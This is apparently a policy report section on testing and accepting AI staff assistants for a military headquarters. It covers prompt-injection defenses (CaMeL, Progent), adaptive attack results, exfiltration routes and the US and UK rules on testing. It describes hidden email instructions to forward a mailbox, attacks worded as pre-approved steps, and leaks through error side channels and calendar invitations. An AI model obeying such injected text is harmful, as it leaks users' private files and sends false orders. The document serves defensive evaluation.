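CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes further by keeping outsiders' text away from the model that decides what to do. For example, an officer might ask the staff assistant to send a colleague the delivery date from the pump supplier's latest email, when that email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox.

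1. One model reads only the officer's request and writes a short program. The program finds the email, extracts a date and sends the date to the colleague.
2. A second model reads the email and returns a date. It has no tools, so it can't forward anything even if it tries to obey the hidden order.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its origin and the people who may see it, and checks those labels before every tool call.

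The colleague's address came from the officer, so the message goes out. If the program had taken the address from the email, the software could have stopped and asked the officer to confirm it. A simpler control that only checks whether the assistant may send mail would have allowed the message in either case. The hidden instruction to forward the mailbox fails because no step in the program does that, however persuasive the email is.

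Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a model with CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended model. None of the injections CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. But CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive, and the supplier has to rebuild the assistant around it.

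CaMeL can't help much when the officer wants the outside text to determine the action, as in "Read this email and do what the contractor asks" or "If this is a meeting request, add it to my calendar." The usual solution is to have the officer approve each action, but people who see fifty approval boxes a day stop reading them. CaMeL also doesn't protect the content of a summary. In the example, the hidden text could still make the second model return a false date, and the colleague would receive it.

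Information can also leak indirectly. For example, an attacker might cause an error that stops the program only if a private file contains a certain word. The attacker could then tell whether the file contains the word by seeing whether a later email arrives. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two similar leaks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python, whose loose handling of data types and errors makes it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language made for the purpose.

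CaMeL also depends on text being correctly labeled as trusted or untrusted. It treats whatever the user types as trusted, so if an officer pastes a contractor's document into the chat window, it handles any instructions in the document as if the officer had written them.

### A first adaptive test of rules on tools

Researchers had tested CaMeL and similar designs mostly with fixed attack sets, the same kind of test on which the twelve broken defenses had once done well. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tried an adaptive attack on a related system, Progent, which checks the name and settings of each tool call against a list of rules. A supplier can add Progent to an existing assistant without rebuilding it.

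The test of Progent used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo's banking, chat and office tasks. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 25.8 percent of scenarios without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6 percent. It targeted the one part of Progent that is a model, which writes the rules and may loosen them after reading new material. The attack text presented the hostile action as a routine step that someone had already approved.

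The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which is a warning sign. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its politer wording made the assistant itself less likely to obey. They wrote a single template by hand and didn't use a search to revise it. They also never tested it without Progent, so nobody knows whether it could have succeeded even with no defense in place. On the office tasks, the standard attack failed every time even without a defense, so those tasks provide no evidence about Progent.

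Progent's drawbacks are clearer. Under attack, the assistant completed 45 percent of its tasks without Progent and 27 percent with it, and Progent made about 15 times as many model calls. Some of the attacks may have failed only because the assistant got less done.

Narisetty and colleagues present all this as a preliminary result that no outside reviewer has checked, and their company builds its own products on the same principle. There is still good reason to expect such designs to hold up better than a filter. An attacker can't get past a fixed rule by rewording alone, and has to reach the goal through actions the rule permits or find a mistake in the software. An office can strengthen Progent's design by having its own staff write the rules, which removes the model this attack targeted. The next test should be an automated search restricted to permitted actions, since a competent attacker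 would try that.

### What code can enforce in defense work

Software can enforce a rule if it can check the rule without understanding the text. Every other rule depends on the judgment of a model, either the main one or a filter, or of the user.

| Task | What code can enforce | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Sending mail | Approved addresses only; no files that carry a marker string | Whether a message to a colleague is true and the officer wants it sent |
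| Updating a supply tracker | Permitted fields and ranges; a confirmation button | Whether the new date or quantity is correct |
| Summarizing captured documents | No access to mail or other outgoing tools | Whether the summary is faithful to the documents |
| Answering questions about weapons | Access by role; a cap on prompts per day | Which questions to refuse, and how much an answer gives away |
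| Logging in to other systems | Passwords stay outside the model | Whether the assistant needs to log in for this task |

Filters like Anthropic's are most useful for the fourth row. No simple rule can separate a question about storing shells from one about building a bomb, and the subject is narrow enough for a supplier to train a filter on it thoroughly. CaMeL suits the first two rows, as long as the officer's request determines the steps in advance.

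In the staff assistant's invented results, an address check enforced in code would stop attackers in 9 of the scenarios where they reached their goal, 4 involving the mailbox and 5 a personnel file. Software that showed only links to approved sites would stop them in another 11. A confirmation button might stop some of the 8 false orders, but only if officers read each draft before they press it. Testers would then have to attack the new rules too, since a file sent to an approved colleague may be forwarded.

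Even if all of this worked perfectly, attackers would still have put a wrong date in a summary in 14 scenarios, while the requirement allows four losses in all. Code can help with some of these too. If the contract database holds the pump's delivery date, code can compare it with the date in the summary and warn the officer when they differ. For a date in an ordinary email, there may be no record to compare it with, in which case the officer has to rely on the model or open the email.

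## Deciding whether to accept, and on what terms

The staff assistant failed 42 of its 80 scenarios, and the requirement allows four failures, so the headquarters office could send it back. But the revised version completes 93 of 100 ordinary tasks, and rules in code could prevent many of the failures. The office should first find out whether a law or an order already decides the matter. In the United States, Congress wants the department to secure its AI systems, and the secretary wants new models in use within weeks. Neither has told program offices to run an adaptive attack.

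### US and UK rules on testing

The Department of Defense's most detailed test rules for AI don't cover language models. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) binds the military services and defense agencies when they run operational tests, which check a system under realistic conditions, but it excludes generative AI until test procedures for it "mature". The manual therefore applies to a network that spots tanks in photographs but not to a language model that reads a headquarters' mail.

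An office can still borrow from the manual. Where the manual applies, testers must keep some test data that the developers never see, and program managers must set criteria for new tests after fielding. Tests of whether a system survives attack must include evasion, meaning attempts to deceive the system. The manual has no instruction for testers to revise an attack that fails.

Manual 5000.103 may fill part of the gap. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the manual sets procedures for cyber testing during development across all the department's systems, which presumably include assistants built on language models. A cyber test can concentrate on servers and accounts, so the office should ask whether the planned test includes instructions hidden in email.

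The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets U.S. defense policy. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to establish a department-wide AI security policy that covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks. The law binds the secretary, and program offices have to follow the resulting policy. The policy must contain standards for testing and monitoring, but Congress did not specify the kind of test. A policy that required only a single run of an old attack list could satisfy the wording.

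The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers suppliers. It requires the secretary to develop a security framework that addresses tampering by adversaries, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and then to write the resulting practices into the regulation for defense contracts. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the framework will also become part of the department's cybersecurity certification program for contractors. Here too, Congress did not mention adaptive attacks, but it did tell the secretary to weigh the benefits of new requirements against the drawbacks of slowing deployment.

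Another section of the same act, 1533, orders a standard way of assessing the department's AI models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the framework isn't due until June 2027 and the first assessments until January 2028, although developers release new models many times a year. Congress also set no performance thresholds, and the duty to assess covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. A headquarters office with 200 staff might never come under it. (Intelligence agencies will have testing standards of their own, which the act also orders, according to Lawfare.)

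The closest thing to a requirement for adaptive attacks is a provision in a bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The subcommittee text of May 2026 would have the department set up "adversarial testing" for AI on shared platforms such as GenAI.mil, which testers could read as either adaptive attacks or a fixed attack set. The provision also sets a goal of having new systems running within 30 days of their public release. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July, and that the Senate had not taken up its own by 17 November. Neither bill is binding now, and both expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes a final act.

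The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has also published advice. Its *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announces a set of assessments for project leaders, including 33 tools added for generative AI, and calls the set a "technical resource". Its *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* gives the findings of a group that studied generative AI for the department from August 2023. The group listed "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technology's problems and recommended placing test teams inside pilot projects. Its recommendations are not rules, and neither document mentions adaptive attacks.

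The orders in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the Department of War (2026), by contrast, bind the department and favor speed. Secretary Hegseth wants the latest models available to staff within 30 days of public release and has made this a primary criterion for buying models. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and he set up a board that can waive any requirement not based on a statute. The board can't waive section 1512, but it might be able to waive a test that an office added on its own. An office that wants three weeks for an adaptive attack should be prepared to explain why it needs that time.

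The UK Ministry of Defence has a directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The part published in November 2024 is mandatory inside the ministry and makes named people responsible for the risks of AI systems. This gives a British office buying a language model a binding policy to start from, which the American manual doesn't provide. But JSP 936 is a general AI policy, not a test procedure for guardrails, so the office would have to write its own specification for the adaptive attack.

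### Four possible decisions

An office can reject a guarded system, accept it as delivered, accept it for a narrower use, or accept it with code that limits its actions.

Rejecting the product makes sense when the office can't tolerate what attackers achieved and can't prevent it without making the product useless. Even a justified rejection carries a risk, because staff who don't get an approved assistant may paste official material into a public one. Task Force Lima recommended expanding the department's own secured platforms partly for this reason.

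Accepting a product as delivered makes sense when its worst failure would be a nuisance. For example, if an assistant reads only published regulations and can't send anything, an attacker who controls it completely can make it give a wrong answer about travel allowances.

Narrowing the use means removing a task, a group of users or a source of data. The office should do this by cutting off access rather than by telling people to be careful. Removing the assistant's access to the personnel folder prevents it from leaking the files there, which users' promises not to open the folder can't do.

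Limits in code leave the task in place and check the action before it happens. The office keeps more of what it is paying for than if it removed the connection, but it needs to do more testing, because an attacker can look for a way around the check.

Whatever it decides, the office should record the exact version, the connections and the restrictions. Otherwise a supplier could later argue that the office knowingly accepted the product for every use.

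### The case against a pass mark

A critic could object that no attack success rate, however low, proves that a product is safe. The rate describes only the attackers who took part. A third team might have broken scenarios on the staff assistant that both the software and the people missed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that "comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components". For a language model, comprehensive testing is impossible because nobody can try every email a stranger might write.

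Real attackers also look for a scenario that works and reuse it, rather than choosing scenarios at random. The staff assistant can fail four scenarios and still pass. If one of those failures sends out personnel files, an attacker could repeat it to steal a file every week.

Both points are correct, and together they rule out the word "certified". But somebody still has to decide whether to accept the product. If the office refuses to set a standard in advance, that decision will probably be made after seeing the results and under pressure from people who want the product. A standard can also be useful without promising safety. Testing laboratories rate burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with specified tools. A buyer with a 30-minute safe knows that a burglar can open it, and arranges for a guard to check it more often than every 30 minutes.

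A product that exceeds the pass mark's limit on successful attacks has conclusively failed, provided the successes are real. Staying within the limit is less conclusive, because later attackers may do better than the testers.

### A rule based on the worst outcome

For an office that accepts all this, a reasonable rule is to accept a use only if it could tolerate the worst outcome that any tester reached within the attack budget, repeated as often as an attacker liked. In practice:

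1. Before the test, the office lists what the assistant can read and do, and the official who would answer for the harm sorts the possible outcomes into tolerable and intolerable.
2. Testers attack with the full budget. Every outcome that they reach even once counts as available to an attacker.
3. If an intolerable outcome is available, the office removes the connection, limits the action in code or rejects the product.
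4. Testers attack the changed system with the same budget.
5. If an intolerable outcome was never reached but only a model stands in its way, the office still adds a limit in code or removes the data.

The fifth step is needed because a test in which no attack succeeds proves little about rare events. The staff assistant has 32 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is to steal a mailbox or a personnel file. If the testers had failed in all 32, they could have ruled out only a true success rate above about 9 percent, and only for attackers like themselves.

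A pass mark based only on failure rate can favor the wrong assistant. Suppose two assistants are tested on the same 80 scenarios. The first fails three, and each time an attacker steals a personnel file. The second fails 20, and each time an unwanted link appears in an answer. Only the first passes a 5 percent limit on failures, but an office that can filter links and can't recall a stolen file should prefer the second.

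A single lucky success can disqualify a good product, which is harsh, but the office has already decided that an attacker may make 500 attempts. If that seems too strict, the office should justify allowing fewer attempts before the test, not discount the result afterward. A supplier might also complain that officials will call every outcome intolerable to protect themselves. It helps to decide which outcomes are intolerable before anyone knows the results, and to give that job to someone who would also suffer from not having the product.

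The attack success rate still matters for outcomes that the office can tolerate occasionally but not often, and the office sets a separate limit on the rate for these. For example, one wrong date a month is a nuisance, but the summaries are worthless if most of them contain one.

### The staff assistant's decision

In the same invented example, the responsible official had said that the office could not tolerate the theft of a mailbox or a personnel file, or false orders sent out without anyone there seeing them. A few misplaced links or wrong dates were tolerable. The testers reached all five goals, so the office can't accept the assistant as delivered.

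Seventeen of the 42 broken scenarios depend on outgoing mail, because the goal was to send out a mailbox, a personnel file or a false order. Of the 100 legitimate tasks, 28 also end with a sent message.

| Decision | Scenarios still broken, at best | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Accept as delivered | 42 of 80 | 93 of 100 tasks completed |
| Remove the sending tool | 25 of 80 | At most 72 of 100 tasks completed |
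| Hold each message until the officer confirms it | 25 of 80 | One more click for each message |
| Also show only links to approved sites | 14 of 80 | Some useful links disappear |
| Reject | None | No assistant |

Without the sending tool, the model could not meet the requirement for 90 completed tasks, so the office chooses confirmation and the link rule instead. Ordinary software will hold every outgoing message and show the officer its recipients, attachments and full text. Nothing the model writes can release the message.

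Even at best, this leaves the 14 scenarios with wrong dates, more than three times the limit. The office shouldn't hide them by changing how it counts. It can amend the requirement openly, ask the supplier for a lower price in return, and record that a named official has accepted the weakness. It also lets officers use a summary to find an email but requires them to open the email before acting on a date. Some will forget, which in this office might mean a wasted trip to meet a pump that hasn't arrived, but an office that schedules ammunition deliveries should probably decide differently.

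### Attacking the confirmation step

The figure of 25 assumes that the software never releases a message by itself and that officers reject every hostile draft. Testers have to check both assumptions.

They repeat all 48 scenarios that involve outgoing mail, not only the 17 in which they succeeded before, because an attacker facing a new control will try new methods. For example, a text might get the assistant to put stolen data into a calendar invitation, which could leave through a different tool. They also look for ordinary software faults, such as a message that changes after the officer has approved it. Suppose they find the calendar route, the supplier closes it, and a second full round of attacks gets no message out without the officer clicking to approve it.

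The officers need to be tested separately, so the testers mix hostile drafts in with genuine ones during a normal working week. The officers approve 1 of 20 drafts with a personnel file attached and 7 of 20 false orders. A strange attachment is easy to notice, but a false order can look like a message the officer might have sent.

The office adds an approved-address rule so that a careless click can't send a file to a stranger. It also has the supplier change the confirmation box to list every outside email the assistant read before writing the draft. With this warning, other officers approve 2 of 20 false orders. That looks better than the earlier 7, but with only 20 drafts, the true approval rate could still be about 30 percent.

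The official had called false orders intolerable if they left the office unseen. An officer now sees each one, though some still get through. The official could accept this for requests to update a spreadsheet but not for orders to move equipment, and software can't reliably tell the two apart. So the office accepts the assistant for six months but also bars it from writing to subordinate units. It can send mail only to the approved contractors and to colleagues in the same headquarters, who can walk down the hall and ask whether an order is real.

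After these changes, the testers run the 100 tasks again, and the assistant completes 91. If it had completed 85, the product would have been safer but would still have failed, this time for completing too few tasks.

### Terms to put in the contract

Most of this work depends on things only the supplier can provide, and the office has the most leverage before it signs. The periods in the table are examples, not standards.

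| Term | What the contract should give the office |
|---|---|
| Test access | An account on the exact version for delivery, with filter scores; the same product with guardrails off; logs of the supplier's own attacks |
| Permission to attack | Written consent for named testers from the supplier, the base model's developer and the cloud host |
| Notice of changes | Thirty days' warning before any change to the model, filters, system prompt or tools, with early access to the new version |
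| Repair times | A dangerous tool switched off within one day; a repair within 14 days for intolerable outcomes and 60 days for others |
| Return to an earlier version | The last accepted version kept available for 90 days after an update |

The office can easily overlook that it needs permission to attack the model. Suppliers' standard terms often forbid customers from trying to get around safeguards, and an automatic system may suspend a tester's account mid-run. A reseller's consent isn't enough if another company runs the model and can block the account. The consent should also cover contractors who test for the office and protect them from legal claims for work within the agreed limits.

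Test access will cause the most argument. Under Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, testers should seek contract access to a developer's models, including their trained parameters. The manual doesn't bind purchases of language models, but an office can cite it as a precedent. A commercial developer will probably refuse to hand over the parameters. That may not weaken the tests much, since attack searches that work directly on text have often done as well as those that use a model's internals. Access to a version without guardrails matters more, and the supplier can host that version on its own machines.

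The contract also has to define when a fault counts as repaired, because a supplier can block the exact email that testers used and report the fault as closed within an hour. The office should count a fault as repaired only after testers have attacked the new version with a fresh adaptive search and run the ordinary tasks again. Supplier engineers need the successful attack texts to make the repair, but the office can hold some back to test whether the repair covers attacks the engineers haven't seen.

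The contract should require notice of even small changes. The staff assistant became much easier to attack when the supplier relaxed its filter, although the base model hadn't changed. A contract that requires notice only of "new models" would not have covered this change.

The January strategy helps on one point by directing program managers to insist on open interfaces, which let another company replace a component without the main contractor's help. An office can then swap a weak filter for a better one and keep the rest of the product, but the new combination needs its own test.

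### Testing again after updates

A full adaptive test takes three weeks and up to 40,000 attempts, which is too much to repeat for every change. The office can instead fit each test to the change.

After any update, testers replay the attack texts that worked before and run the 100 ordinary tasks at the same time. Replaying one text six times for each of the 42 broken scenarios takes 252 attempts, which software can finish in an afternoon. Because the replay uses a fixed set of attacks, passing it doesn't show that the new version is secure.

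If the supplier has changed a filter, its threshold or the system prompt, testers also run a new adaptive search on the scenarios with intolerable outcomes. They run the full test if the assistant gets a new base model, tool or data source, or if its users change. An assistant accepted for a headquarters may behave the same way in an embassy, but it will face different attackers and have access to different files.

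The office should repeat the adaptive test now and then even if the product hasn't changed, because attackers improve, as Kurakin and colleagues found when they attacked Gemini 4 Argon with a stronger model. A yearly test with the best available attack model would catch some of these improvements, and so would a smaller test whenever researchers publish an attack on the same kind of guardrail.

The 30-day target for new models leaves little time for testing and repairs. If the supplier gives access on the day of public release, three weeks of testing leave about nine days for repairs, new attacks and a decision. With access a month earlier, the office could finish most of the work before the 30 days begin. The request has precedent, since OpenAI has already given British and American government testers early access to some products, though a small office has less bargaining power than a national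 institute. Several offices buying the same product could share one test of the common parts, and each could then attack only its own tools and data.

### Watching the system in use

After the test ends, outsiders can still send mail for as long as the assistant runs, so the office needs logs of what the assistant read, which tools it called, what scores the filters gave and what the officer approved. A log of only the officer's prompts would leave out a hostile email, because the officer didn't type it.

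Software can watch for the simpler signs. It can raise an alarm when an outgoing message contains a marker string planted in a sensitive file, when the assistant tries an address that isn't on the list, or when the filter blocks many emails from one sender. The confirmation box also produces useful evidence. If an officer approves 200 drafts in a row in under two seconds each, the box has stopped working as a control for that officer, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

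Other attacks leave no such trace. A summary with a false date looks like any other, so the office can have someone compare a small random sample of summaries with the original emails each week. A log with no alarms may mean that nobody is attacking or that the alarms miss the attacks. To check, testers can send a harmless injection every month, without telling the staff, and see whether it sets off the alarms and whether anyone responds.

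When something goes wrong, the office needs the power to act before it understands the cause. Manual 5000.101 asks testers to support systems that can raise alerts, disengage automatically and return to an earlier version or a "safer mode". For the staff assistant, the obvious safer mode is for software to switch off sending and leave reading on. Someone should practice this switch once before it is needed.

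The House subcommittee's draft has a sensible definition of a reportable incident. It includes any case in which an AI system operates outside its approved guardrails, and any case that could foreseeably have caused significant harm, whether or not it did. A hostile draft that an officer catches at the confirmation box would therefore count as an incident. For the most serious incidents, the subcommittee's draft would require a documented plan and proof that the fix is in place before the system continues operating. An office can adopt these terms without waiting for Congress.

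### Fielding fast or testing first

Hegseth argues in his strategy that moving too slowly endangers the department more than fielding models with "imperfect alignment" does. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the department's research chief, also believes the department has historically used too little AI. An opponent that fields its tools sooner also learns from them sooner. Staff discover good uses and bad habits that no test would have shown, and Task Force Lima recommended rapid pilots for much the same reason.

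Approving models faster may also improve security. Newer models seem to resist weak attacks better, so an office that spends a year approving one version may leave its staff on an older model that is easier to attack than the one it is still testing.

The argument for testing first is that withdrawing a bad assistant doesn't undo the theft of a personnel file. Withdrawal also gets harder once people have built their work around the product, so a promise to test later may not mean much. "Imperfect alignment" is also a poor description of prompt injection, because a model that sometimes misunderstands its user makes mistakes more or less at random, while an enemy with a working injection chooses when to use it and against whom. Adopting the assistant quickly can then help the enemy too, by giving them access to the headquarters' mail.

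Section 1513 requires the secretary to weigh these costs. Based on the January strategy, Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to lean toward speed, and they think Congress may have to press for a serious comparison. The right answer depends on the system. If a mail assistant is delayed by three weeks, officers write their own mail in the meantime. The same delay to a tool that warns troops of incoming drones could lead to deaths, so a commander might sensibly accept a known weakness to have the tool now.

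The office can also separate the parts of a product that need testing from those that don't. Most of the harm comes from access to private mail and personnel files, and from the ability to send mail. Without these, an attacker has little to steal and no way to get it out. The headquarters office could have let its staff use the assistant on published regulations from the first day, and spent the three weeks attacking the version that reads and sends their mail.
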